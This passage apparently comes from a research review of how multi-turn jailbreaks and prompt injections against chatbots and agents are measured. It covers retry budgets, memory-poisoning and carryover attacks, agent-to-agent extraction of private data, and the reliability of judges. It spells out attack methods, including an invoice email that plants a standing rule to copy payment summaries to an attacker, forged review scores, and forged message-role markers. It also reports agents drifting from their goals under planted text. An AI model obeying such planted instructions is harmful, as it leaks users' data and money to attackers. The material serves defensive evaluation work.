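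In one sense, every success in the matrix is also a single-turn attack. In one battle, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as a conference's meta-reviewer and had to decide on a paper whose scores were too low. The attacker wrote the author's rebuttal. Gemini resisted for eleven rounds, then accepted a twelfth rebuttal that contained forged review scores. It had no memory of the first eleven, so the twelfth rebuttal worked by itself, although the attacker had used the earlier rounds to find it.

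An attacker who finds such a message can reuse it without searching again. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences against the same model in fresh sessions, about two-thirds of the replays succeeded. At Dana's firm, a fake invoice refined over 15 mornings on her assistant may therefore work on a colleague's assistant on the first morning. A limit on tries per user would do little to stop the second attack.

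### Memory on each side

To find out whether the attackers learned, Jain and colleagues ran a control in which some attackers couldn't see their earlier messages or the defender's replies. Both groups had 15 tries per battle. The attackers with history won 13 of 36 battles and those without won 0 of 36. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, even though the control covers only three scenarios. (Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Without them the result is 11 to 0.)

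Learning from failure therefore helped attackers far more than repetition did in these scenarios, though not every attacker was good at it. With history, Opus 4.6 won 11 of 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. An attacker given the same instructions 15 times may also write similar messages each time, and so make fewer than 15 distinct tries. The control can't show whether an attacker with history learns what works or merely avoids repeating itself.

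A further control varied whether the defender remembered the whole exchange or started fresh every round, with half the conditions using each setup. Jain and colleagues also varied what they told the attacker about the defender, so some attackers had the wrong description. Opus 4.6 attacked all three models in three scenarios, with 54 battles in each condition.

| | Defender starts afresh each round | Defender remembers |
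|---|---|---|
| Attacker told to expect fresh sessions | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| Attacker told to expect one conversation | 3.7% | 14.8% |

Letting the defender remember earlier messages cut the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%, with the attacker's instructions unchanged. This is probably because a defender with memory sees a series of suspicious messages, while one without memory sees only the latest. *Magnet* explains its results in a similar way.

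But nearly all of the reduction came from one scenario. In the top row, successes in the meeting-notes scenario fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. They fell only from 13 to 11 in the scenario where the defender must protect a password, and stayed at 5 in the conference scenario. Memory evidently helps against some attacks and makes little difference to others, but three scenarios are too few to tell which kind is more common.

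The attacker's instructions had a larger effect than the defender's memory. Against defenders that started afresh, the ASR was 57.4% with the correct description and 3.7% with the wrong one. Against defenders that remembered, the wrong description worked better than the correct one. An attacker told to hold a conversation may use its early messages for preparation, which doesn't help against a defender that forgets them. The attacker may also have been bad at conversational attacks.

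When each defender faces an attacker with the correct description, the figures are 57.4% for separate tries and 14.8% for a conversation, so the conversation handicapped the attacker here. In the meeting-notes scenario, every message is another attempt to plant the same thing, and a defender that remembers earlier messages can notice the repetition. A conversation may not be a handicap in direct misuse. For example, if someone tells Dana's assistant to clear out the folders it has just listed, the attack works only if the assistant remembers the list.

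### Equal budgets for conversational attacks

Multi-turn attacks usually get several tries, each in a new conversation. *MT-JailBench* measures how much of their success comes from these extra tries, using chat models without tools. It splits each attack into five parts: a strategy, a generator that writes the messages, a method for rewriting a message that failed, a rule for when to continue, retry or start over, and a judge. A tester can then run all the attacks under the same limits or swap a single part.

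The budget experiment ran five published attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours. The larger budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 interactions, where an interaction is one message to the target and its reply. The smaller budget allowed 10 interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Conversations could last up to five turns under both budgets, so the experiment varied the amount of search but not the maximum conversation length.

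| Attack | Extra search in the larger budget | ASR on GPT-5, larger budget | ASR on GPT-5, smaller budget | Change across four models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Up to 10 retries per turn | 24.1% | 24.8% | −3.2 to +5.0 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 3 planned conversations instead of 1 | 71.1% | 65.4% | −7.5 to 0.0 |
| X-Teaming | 10 strategies instead of 1 | 56.6% | 31.8% | −31.3 to −16.2 |
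| ActorBreaker | 5 plans instead of 1 | 35.2% | 15.1% | −35.9 to −20.1 |
| Chain of Attack | 3 planned conversations instead of 1, more rewrites | 81.1% | 45.9% | −35.2 to −12.0 |

The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. The attacks didn't all have the same judge, so scores can be compared only within a row.

X-Teaming and ActorBreaker lost the most consistently, and both are designed to start a new conversation with a new plan when one fails, which gives them another try. On GPT-5, X-Teaming's ASR fell by 25 points when it had one strategy instead of ten, although each conversation could be just as long. A large part of its published success therefore comes from more tries. The same probably applies to STING, which uses ten strategies per prompt, though nobody has run it under these limits.

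Crescendo, which gradually steers a harmless conversation towards the harmful goal, had about the same success rate with the smaller budget. On GPT-4o it did five points better. Fewer retries are unlikely to help an attacker, so five points is a reasonable guess at how much these results vary from run to run. Since Crescendo's results barely changed, a large number of retries can't explain its success. But the smaller budget still allowed up to 10 interactions, so this doesn't prove that Crescendo succeeds because it spreads the attack over several turns.

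When the experimenters swapped parts between attacks, the message generator made the most difference. Crescendo's and X-Teaming's generators did best. Both write each message based on the conversation so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. The attacks also differ in other ways, but this result fits Jain and colleagues' finding that an attacker gains a great deal from reading the replies.

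Another experiment in *MT-JailBench* compared two ways of varying repeated conversations. X-Teaming's generator used a new named strategy each time, while Crescendo's generator kept one strategy and relied on a high temperature for variety. Over 15 runs, Crescendo's generator succeeded sooner, but both ended with similar success rates, and some behaviours were never elicited by either generator. The named strategies made the opening messages slightly more varied, but averaged over whole conversations, the messages were about equally varied under both methods. Ten named strategies may therefore produce fewer than ten distinct attacks.

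### Conversations rewritten as one prompt

If the back-and-forth matters, an attack should work less well as a single prompt containing all its messages. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough* (titled *M2S* in the ACL 2025 version), using 537 successful conversations from Li and colleagues' 2024 study of human attackers. They kept only the human's messages and used fixed rules to arrange them as a bulleted list, a numbered list or Python code. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, all chat models from 2024 and well behind current ones.

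| Model | Original conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python code | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

Ha and colleagues report in their abstract that the single prompts outperformed the conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure comes from the last column, which allows the attacker three tries with single prompts but only one with a conversation. Taken separately, the single-prompt formats beat the conversations in six of the twelve comparisons and lost in the other six. Llama 3 70B was less vulnerable to every format than to the original conversations. A fairer summary than the paper's title is that single prompts work about as well as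 conversations, depending on the model.

The last column also shows how far off the simple formula can be. If the three formats had failed independently on Llama 3 70B, at least one would have worked in 94% of cases, but the actual figure was 70.6%. Most conversations that failed in one format also failed in the others, so the extra tries added little.

The single prompts also tended to produce less harmful answers. When Ha and colleagues counted only responses that received the highest possible harm score, the single prompts did worse than the conversations in ten of twelve comparisons, with a drop of 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and the bulleted list. Some tactics, such as telling the model to continue from its own refusal, tended to work less well in a single prompt, while others, such as burying the request among irrelevant instructions, tended to work better.

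This experiment doesn't test conversational attacks at full strength, because the red teamers wrote their messages in response to other models and nobody adjusted them for the new targets. It shows that the order and format of the messages matter less than one might expect when the attacker can't react to replies, but it provides little evidence about attackers who can. The results may not carry over to agents either, since *Magnet*'s single prompts had the lowest average ASR of its three conditions.

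*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead removed turns one at a time from successful attacks on chat models. The researchers deleted one earlier message and its reply, kept the attacker's last message unchanged and had the model answer again. The new answer was safe in 47.1% of cases, so the deleted turn seemed necessary, while the attack still worked in the other 52.9%. Among conversations where the attack had failed, deleting a turn made it succeed in 5.9% of cases, which suggests that an earlier message had made the model more likely to answer safely.

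These percentages are rough. A model's answers vary, so some deletions will have appeared to matter only because the second answer happened to be safe. Asking for a second answer with nothing deleted would show how often that happens. The method can also miss turns that matter, because if two messages have the same effect, deleting only one of them makes it look redundant.

The same paper compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on three small open models, using the same judge throughout. AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-turn method, had a higher ASR than the multi-turn attacks ActorAttack and Crescendo on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On gpt-oss-20b, none of the three single-turn methods exceeded 6%, while ActorAttack reached 27% to 41%, depending on the set of harmful requests. The conversation may therefore be what makes the attack possible on some models, while a good single prompt works better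 on others, and an average over models would hide this difference.

### Varying only the agent's memory

None of these studies fully separates the effect of more turns from the effect of more tries. Song and colleagues come close in one respect, because they used the same goals for single prompts and conversations and allowed one attempt at each. But the attacker sends six messages in a six-turn conversation and only one in the single-prompt condition, so the single-prompt attacker should have had six prompts, each in a fresh session. Song and colleagues found that the gap widens with more turns, but we would also expect that if only the number of messages mattered.

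A cleaner test would compare two conditions with the same goals, the same judge and the same number of messages to the agent. The agent would remember the conversation in one condition and start afresh after every message in the other. The attacker would remember everything in both, so it could learn equally well from failure. The difference in ASR would then measure how much the agent's memory helps the attacker. If the fresh sessions had the higher ASR, as they did in Jain and colleagues' control, memory would be protecting the agent.

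Their control also shows why the attacker needs an accurate description of each condition. If they had tested only with instructions written for a conversation, fresh sessions would have looked safer (3.7% against 14.8%). They found the opposite with instructions written for fresh sessions. Ideally, a tester would tune the attacker separately for each condition and compare the best results.

A comparison could also reasonably equalise the budget by tokens instead of messages. In Ha and colleagues' data, a conversation used an average of 2,732 tokens, including the model's replies, and a rewritten prompt used 1,096. An attacker who pays by the token could therefore send about two and a half single prompts for the price of one conversation. If studies reported results for every number of messages up to the limit and listed successes case by case, readers could apply whichever budget fits their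 situation.

With an agent, the tester has to reset files and settings as well as the chat. Otherwise, information left over from one session would carry into the condition that is supposed to start fresh.

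## Attacks that take effect later

Some attacks do their harm several steps, turns or sessions after the agent reads the attacker's content. A test that ends with the agent's first answer records these as failed attacks. Testers who reset the agent's files and memory between sessions can compare conditions cleanly, but they will miss attacks that rely on those files or memory to carry over into a later session.

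### A planted rule in the office assistant

Suppose Dana's assistant keeps a memory file that the framework loads at the start of every session, and an attacker emails her an invoice.

1. Dana asks for the due date. The assistant opens the email, which also contains a note, presented as an office convention, about where to send copies of payment summaries in future.
2. The assistant puts the right date in the calendar and saves the convention to its memory file. It sends nothing to anyone. A benchmark that checks for the attacker's goal at the end of the run, as AgentDojo does, would stop here and record a completed task and a failed attack.
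3. Dana deletes the email. The attacker does nothing more.
4. Two weeks later, in a new session, Dana asks the assistant to send her manager a summary of the month's payments. The framework loads the memory file, and the assistant sends the summary to the manager and to the attacker.
5. The same thing happens every month until someone reads the memory file.

A tester who inspected the file after step 2 would find the planted rule but wouldn't know whether the assistant would follow it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), which presents a benchmark for such attacks, criticizes AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, for measuring an injection's effect only in the session where the agent reads it.

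### Delays within a task

The delay can also last only a few steps. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) points out that InjecAgent plants its content only in the result of the first tool call, so it can't show whether the same content would work later in a task.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark of 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments. It covers five types of long-horizon attack, each with its own limit on turns.

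- Intent hijacking (7 turns): a malicious user persuades the agent over a conversation to carry out a harmful task.
- Tool chaining (20 turns): a malicious user asks for a series of harmless-looking tool calls that add up to the harmful task.
- Objective drifting (15 turns): text on the pages the agent reads moves it away from the user's goal.
- Task injection (5 turns): planted content leads the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through a plausible intermediate action, such as searching the mailbox.
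- Memory poisoning (12 turns): planted content enters the agent's memory as a user preference and later makes it accept a risky request.

A planner model designs each attack, an attacker model carries it out and revises it, and a judge model decides whether it worked. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each type.

| Backbone model | Mean of the five types | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning |
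|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.5% | 78.1% | 96.3% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.5% | 53.3% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 86.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.2% | 59.8% | 94.6% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.7% | 46.2% | 95.9% | 15.8% | 43.1% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9% | 27.2% | 73.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 38.8% |

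(The paper prints an overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but its five rates average 60.2%. The other five means match.)

Vulnerability varied widely by attack type, which the mean does not show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection but completed nearly three-quarters of the tool chains. Gemini 3 Flash rarely drifted but was the most vulnerable of the six models to memory poisoning. On Qwen-3, successful attacks took an average of 4.6 turns for intent hijacking and 8.5 for tool chaining, so a one-turn test would probably have missed most of them.

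Jiang and colleagues also compared their task injection with AgentDojo's supplied attack, which plants the whole instruction at once. The ASR rose from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1, but barely changed on Gemini 3 Flash and stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They credit the gradual diversion, but the gain can't be attributed to the delay alone. Their algorithm rewrites the planted content based on the agent's tool calls and reasoning, then runs the agent again, up to five times, while the supplied attack is fixed. Their printed example also forges the markers that separate a user's messages from the system's, which doesn't require several turns.

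Their conclusion that defences against one-shot attacks transfer badly is also only partly right. A detector that scans tool results for malicious instructions cut the success rate of task injection on Qwen-3 from 93.1% to 6.9%. It did far less against memory poisoning on the same model (48.0% to 41.2%), probably because a short statement about a user's preferences looks like ordinary information. The results table lists only attack success rates, so it is unclear how much the detector interferes with legitimate tasks.

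### Drift without a visible error

Objective drifting is hard to score because the result may look fine. In one *AgentLAB* example, the agent had instructions to keep costs down and had to find a quick-drying T-shirt for under $70. In a clean run it paid $13.71. When the search results and product pages contained planted text promoting premium products, it paid $49.99. Both purchases would pass a check of the price limit alone. Jiang and colleagues detect the drift by comparing the two runs. But some of their planted text openly contradicts the instruction to save money, so their ASR for this type doesn't measure gradual influence alone.

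Agents can drift from their goals during long tasks even when an attacker doesn't revise anything. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) found that all the agents tested drifted under adversarial pressure, and that they drifted further after spending longer on an intermediate goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most newer models kept to their goal under the same kind of pressure in a simulation where the agent trades stocks for a fictional hedge fund. But they often drifted when they were given the context of a weaker agent that had already done so. A test that starts every agent with an empty context would miss this, but agents that take over unfinished work start with context from the previous agent.

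### Storage and activation as separate stages

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls injections that keep working once the attacker has gone "carryover attacks". Its benchmark, CarryoverBench, appeared in October 2026 and has 101 attack tasks in 12 personal-assistant scenarios, such as email, banking and travel booking. The attacker plants content once, for example in an email or on a product page, and can do nothing afterwards.

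The agents run in Nanobot, a small open-source framework that keeps two files between sessions: a memory file, which it adds to the system prompt, and a list of recurring tasks. By default, a timer starts the agent every 30 minutes to carry out these tasks with no user present. Thirty-five of the attacks are ordinary injections that take effect immediately, 30 use the task list and 36 use the memory file.

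Xu and colleagues score the delayed attacks in two stages. A program first checks whether the agent has written the attacker's content to one of the files. Then a fresh agent starts with the same files and no chat history, and the program checks whether it takes the harmful action. They repeat the second stage five times. An attack succeeds only if both stages do:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr(\text{stored}) \times \Pr(\text{activated} \mid \text{stored})$$

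In the table, every figure is a share of all attacks of that kind, including those that the agent never stored.

| Backbone model | Immediate attacks: ASR | Task list: stored | Task list: activated, round 1 | Task list: activated, round 5 | Memory: stored | Memory: activated, round 1 | Memory: activated, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
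| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GLM-5 | 34.3% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 30.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.1% | 93.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 41.7% |

Getting the agent to store the instruction was the main obstacle. Once harmful tasks were on the list, each of the five models carried out roughly 90% or more of them in at least one round. The samples are small, though. GPT-5.4 stored only one harmful task and three memory instructions, so its near-perfect activation rate is based on four cases.

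In one scenario, an email that appears to come from a colleague asks the assistant to restore a recurring status report containing an outside link. GLM-5 added the report to its task list and sent it with the link when the timer next triggered a run. GPT-5.4 left the same request for the user to review and did the rest of the inbox work.

GLM-5 followed four of the nine planted instructions it had stored in memory, a smaller share than the other models. It hesitated to send anything to an unfamiliar address, but it had not identified the instructions as planted. In one case it replied that it couldn't publish social media posts, although it had published two in the previous session, so it didn't complete the user's task either.

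Scoring the stages separately also shows where a defence works. A set of safety principles in the system prompt reduced the share of harmful tasks that GLM-5 stored from 40.0% to 3.3%. The same principles failed on Qwen3, which stored more memory instructions with them than without. Two other defences labelled the files as untrusted or told agents that they could edit or delete suspicious entries, which no agent ever did. Where the defences helped, it was almost entirely by preventing storage, so they would do little for an assistant whose memory already holds a planted rule. A single ASR wouldn't reveal this limitation.

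### Whether stored instructions fade

Xu and colleagues report that planted instructions don't measurably decay over five rounds. Their design makes this result likely, because the files stay the same, each round uses the same prompt, and the models run at temperature 0. The five rounds show that an attack is repeatable, but not how its effect changes over time.

For memory attacks, each round also used a request closely related to the planted instruction. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues varied the later request. GLM-5 and Qwen3 had stored 34 instructions between them. They followed 20 when the user repeated the original request, 20 when the user reworded it, and none when the user asked for something else in the same domain or something unrelated. The memory rates in the table are therefore an upper limit, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. This doesn't apply to the task list, which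 needs no user. The memory attacks were also less successful in Hermes, a second framework, where the ASR ranged from 2.8% to 27.8% across four models.

Other benchmarks put ordinary work between the exposure and the later test. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) exposed an agent to a planted rule, checked its memory, removed the attack content and gave it a legitimate task in a new session. It tested the frameworks OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that had stored a rule from outside content followed it in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the framework and model. These rates exclude attacks in which the agent did not store the rule, and the exposure task made storage easier by asking the agent to adopt a workflow convention.

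In a smaller experiment with Claude Code, the attack success rate fell after four unrelated sessions, from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With each model, nine attacks that had worked when tested immediately failed after the four sessions, but three others worked only after them. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), which tested privacy leaks across sessions, found decreases in some scenarios but no steady decline overall.

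*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares five memory systems on sequences of AgentDojo tasks, with a new session for each task. It plants content once, in the first session. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, using planted content that an optimiser had adapted to each memory system.

| Memory system | ASR in the first session | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
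|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |

A single-session test would measure only the first column, which is 4.3% for Graphiti, although the attack later influenced 30.1% of the sequences. In the last column, the attacker has several chances per sequence, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The optimiser also selected content for its later effect. Without optimisation, the first-session ASR in all five systems was higher than the share of later tasks affected.

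In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions, the effect weakened over time in four systems, but in Letta it stayed at about 15% of tasks. When the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before the attack, the planted content affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in Letta. Memora was still affected at least once in 45% of these sequences.

Differences in how memory reaches the model probably explain much of the disagreement. Nanobot loads its whole memory file every time, so a planted rule always reaches the model. A system that searches its memory retrieves only some entries, so a planted rule competes with more entries for retrieval as ordinary ones accumulate.

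### An assistant dealing with an outside agent

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests delayed attacks within a conversation between two agents. The user's assistant plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with a service provider's agent. The provider's agent is helpful but also pursues a hidden goal, which it gives up after a few turns if the assistant resists. Of the benchmark's 864 attacks, 611 are meant to extract private information and 253 are meant to make the assistant misuse its tools or accept options the user wouldn't want.

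Gomaa and colleagues report that privacy attacks succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases and security attacks in 2% to 60%. Both ranges combine results from travel planning, where they tested seven models, with averages over all three domains, where they tested four.

| Assistant's model | Privacy ASR, travel | Privacy ASR, all domains | Security ASR, travel | Security ASR, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
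| GPT-5 | 88.51% | 84.68% | 55.32% | 60.39% |
| Grok 3 | 67.97% | not tested | 42.86% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.16% | not tested | 32.58% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.77% | 72.89% | 4.35% | 10.66% |
| o3-mini | 53.39% | 60.37% | 17.71% | 36.82% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.52% | not tested | 2.15% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.56% | 37.91% | 18.95% | 23.87% |

On travel alone, the lowest privacy ASR was 27.56%, well below the 37% in the reported range.

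Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The privacy results broadly fit this conclusion, although Claude Haiku 3.5 may have leaked little partly because it completed only 65% of the travel plan. The security results don't fit it, since Claude Sonnet 4 completed about 94% of the plan yet had one of the lowest attack success rates.

In the seven attacks that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, the harmful request typically came in the second or third turn. In one, the provider's agent first recommended destinations for a climbing and diving holiday. In its next message, it asked for the traveller's medical insurance number, claiming that the activity companies required it. A one-message test would have missed that request. ConVerse doesn't show whether waiting helped the attacker, because it didn't include a comparison with the same request in the first message.

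### What a test has to record

Testers need the full trajectory, meaning every message, tool call and tool result, because the finished work can look fine even when the agent has caused harm. In ConVerse, an assistant can produce an excellent travel plan after giving away medical details in a message to the provider. In MemHarmBench, when the stored rule came from outside content, the agent followed it, completed the legitimate task and showed no unusual behaviour in an average of 55.7% of cases. A monitor that looked only for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would have missed these cases.

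Testers also need snapshots of memory from before and after each session. Yang and colleagues compared such snapshots and found that planted content spread to new entries in all five memory systems. An agent that acts on a planted rule may save a record of what it did, and that record then supports the rule, so deleting the original entry might not end the attack. Entries can also look harmless individually. *MemPoison* (2026) includes attacks that split a harmful conclusion over several plausible entries and work only when the agent retrieves them together.

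Testers should run later sessions even when a memory check is negative, because the attack may still take effect. In an experiment with instructions planted in web page images, Wang and colleagues found six cases in which the memory check was negative but the agent later made the choice the attacker wanted. They also found six such cases when the instructions were in text.

The later sessions should start new conversations without the attack content but keep the agent's memory and scheduled tasks. They should include related requests, unrelated requests and, for agents that can start work on their own, periods with no user. As a control, an agent that never saw the attack should do the same tasks. In the image experiment, agents that had seen only clean pages still made the attacker's choice in 2.5% of cases.

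## Scoring attacks that take many turns

Once testers have the full record of an attack, they still have to decide whether it succeeded. This is harder for long attacks than for single prompts because the attacker often gets only part of what they wanted.

Suppose an attacker wants Dana's assistant to send the firm's customer list to an outside address. After eight turns, the assistant has refused to send the list but has copied the forty largest customers into an unsent draft addressed to the attacker. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on the judge.

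### Where each kind of judge goes wrong

A state check like AgentDojo's would find no sent message and record a failed attack. It finds only the harm its author thought of, so a check of sent mail would miss the list if the assistant had put it in a shared folder that the attacker can open. A check that runs only at the end also misses harm that leaves no trace in the final state, such as a sent message that the agent later deleted.

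An output rule tests the agent's text or decision against a fixed condition. In Jain and colleagues' vendor scenario, the attacker needed a security score of at least 70, so raising the score from 30 to 69 would count as a failure. A rule that searched the assistant's output for customer names would count the draft as a success, but it would also count a refusal that named a customer.

A model acting as judge can consider the whole situation, but its verdict depends on its instructions and on how much of the conversation it is given. *MT-JailBench* points out that a chatbot may refuse the final request after giving away useful information earlier. A judge that reads only the last reply would miss this.

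Even human judges need a rule for partial success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judge models against 6,642 human labels of chatbot responses. People rated each response from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful, including those for partial answers with caveats or missing steps. They rated whether the chatbot complied, not whether its answer would work, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count.

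Four judge models did only slightly better than a coin flip, on average, when measured against these labels. The sample was hard because people labelled only responses that another judge model had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result means that a "harmful" verdict on an attacked model needs checking, but it doesn't mean that judges are wrong about half of all responses.

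False alarms add up when the attacker has many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attack that never works will still appear to succeed in 63% of cases after 100 tries, since $1-0.99^{100}=0.63$. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that best-of-N jailbreaking, which can use up to 10,000 tries per request, benefits disproportionately from such errors. The paper corrects the attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged successes that are real, so an ASR of 60% with a precision of 50% becomes 30%. This correction does not account for successes the judge missed.

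Talokar and colleagues had people check some of STING's verdicts in Urdu and Telugu. In a sample of 56, the phase-completion checker had a precision of 1.00 and caught 97% of completed phases. In a sample of 83, the refusal detector had a precision of 0.96 but missed 29% of refusals. They say that overly strict refusal detection may have led them to underestimate ASR. Missing refusals is the opposite of being strict, but they could still be right that ASR was underestimated, because an attacker that isn't told about a refusal can't adapt to it.

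With prompt injection, an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *Not All Turns Matter*) studied how to train agents to resist injections. In one of its tests, an agent with the SecOPD defence completed the user's task in 92.5% of 40 cases and the attack succeeded in 30%, so the agent must have done both in at least nine cases. Testers should also report how often the agent completed the user's task without completing the attacker's.

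### Three judges on the same attacks

*MT-JailBench* measured how much the choice of judge affects the results of the five chatbot attacks in its budget experiment. It used three judge models. Two, from Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door, give a yes-or-no verdict. The third, from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, scores harmfulness on a five-point scale. The researchers first counted successes with each attack's own judge, then kept only those that all three judges confirmed. The table gives the ASR under the larger budget.

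| Attack | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three agree | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 25.8% |

Requiring agreement can only lower an ASR, but it lowered some far more than others. On GPT-4o, Crescendo went from 13 points behind Foot-In-The-Door to 47 points ahead. A developer who relied on the original figures would have prepared for Foot-In-The-Door instead of Crescendo.

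The two yes-or-no judges were generally more lenient, and Foot-In-The-Door's judge was especially lenient towards its own attack. In a separate comparison under the smaller budget, Chain of Attack's judge gave Foot-In-The-Door less than half the ASR that Foot-In-The-Door's own judge did, although the two judges broadly agreed on the other attacks. *MT-JailBench* suggests that a judge designed for one attack may overfit to it.

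The drop to 17.6% probably exaggerates Foot-In-The-Door's weakness. An attack stops when its own judge reports a success, so a lenient judge can end the conversation too early. The other judges then score an answer that the attacker might have pushed further. A fairer test would run the attack again and let the stricter judge decide when to stop. Requiring all three judges to agree can also produce wrong scores, since they can share a mistake and one overly strict judge can veto a real success.

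The effects of the judge and the budget can compound. The attack success rate of Chain of Attack on GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 11.3% when the experimenters used the smaller budget and required all three judges to agree.

### Success as a time to event

An ASR with a budget of ten strategies counts a success on the first strategy the same as one on the tenth. Talokar and colleagues distinguish these cases with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse. In STING, time is the number of strategies tried, so a strategy that takes two turns counts the same as one that takes ten.

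Let $S$ be the number of the first strategy that succeeds on a harmful task, with $S=\infty$ if none does. The discovery function is the probability that the attacker has succeeded by strategy $s$:

$$\mathrm{Dis}(s)=\Pr(S\le s)$$

At the end of the budget, this is the ordinary ASR. The hazard is the probability that strategy $s$ succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed:

$$h(s)=\Pr(S=s\mid S\ge s)$$

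The two are linked by $\mathrm{Dis}(s)=1-\prod_{k=1}^{s}(1-h(k))$. If the hazard is always $p$, this becomes $1-(1-p)^s$, the formula for independent tries.

Restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD) summarises the whole curve by adding up the discovery function to the end of the budget:

$$\mathrm{RMJD}(S_{\max})=\sum_{s=1}^{S_{\max}}\mathrm{Dis}(s)$$

Suppose testers attack two agents with the same 100 tasks and up to five strategies per task.

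| Strategy | Agent A: newly broken tasks | Agent A: hazard | Agent A: Dis(s) | Agent B: newly broken tasks | Agent B: hazard | Agent B: Dis(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40.0% | 40% | 4 | 4.0% | 4% |
| 2 | 10 | 16.7% | 50% | 8 | 8.3% | 12% |
| 3 | 5 | 10.0% | 55% | 12 | 13.6% | 24% |
| 4 | 3 | 6.7% | 58% | 16 | 21.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 2 | 4.8% | 60% | 20 | 33.3% | 60% |

Both agents have a final ASR of 60%, but the RMJD is 2.63 for Agent A and 1.40 for Agent B. A task broken by the first strategy adds 5 to an agent's total, one broken by the fifth adds 1, and one that no strategy breaks adds nothing. The RMJD is this total divided by the number of tasks, which is 100.

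Agent A is much weaker than Agent B against an attacker who gives up early. Agent A's hazard falls, probably because the easy tasks break first and the resistant ones remain. Agent B's hazard is still rising at the fifth strategy, so a sixth would probably break many more tasks. RMJD rates Agent A as the weaker of the two, but Agent B might well be weaker against an attacker with ten strategies. Testers should therefore publish the curve along with the summary. RMJD also grows with the budget, so values from studies with different budgets aren't comparable.

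In STING's results, the five models ranked in the same order however many strategies the attacker had, so RMJD didn't change the ranking.

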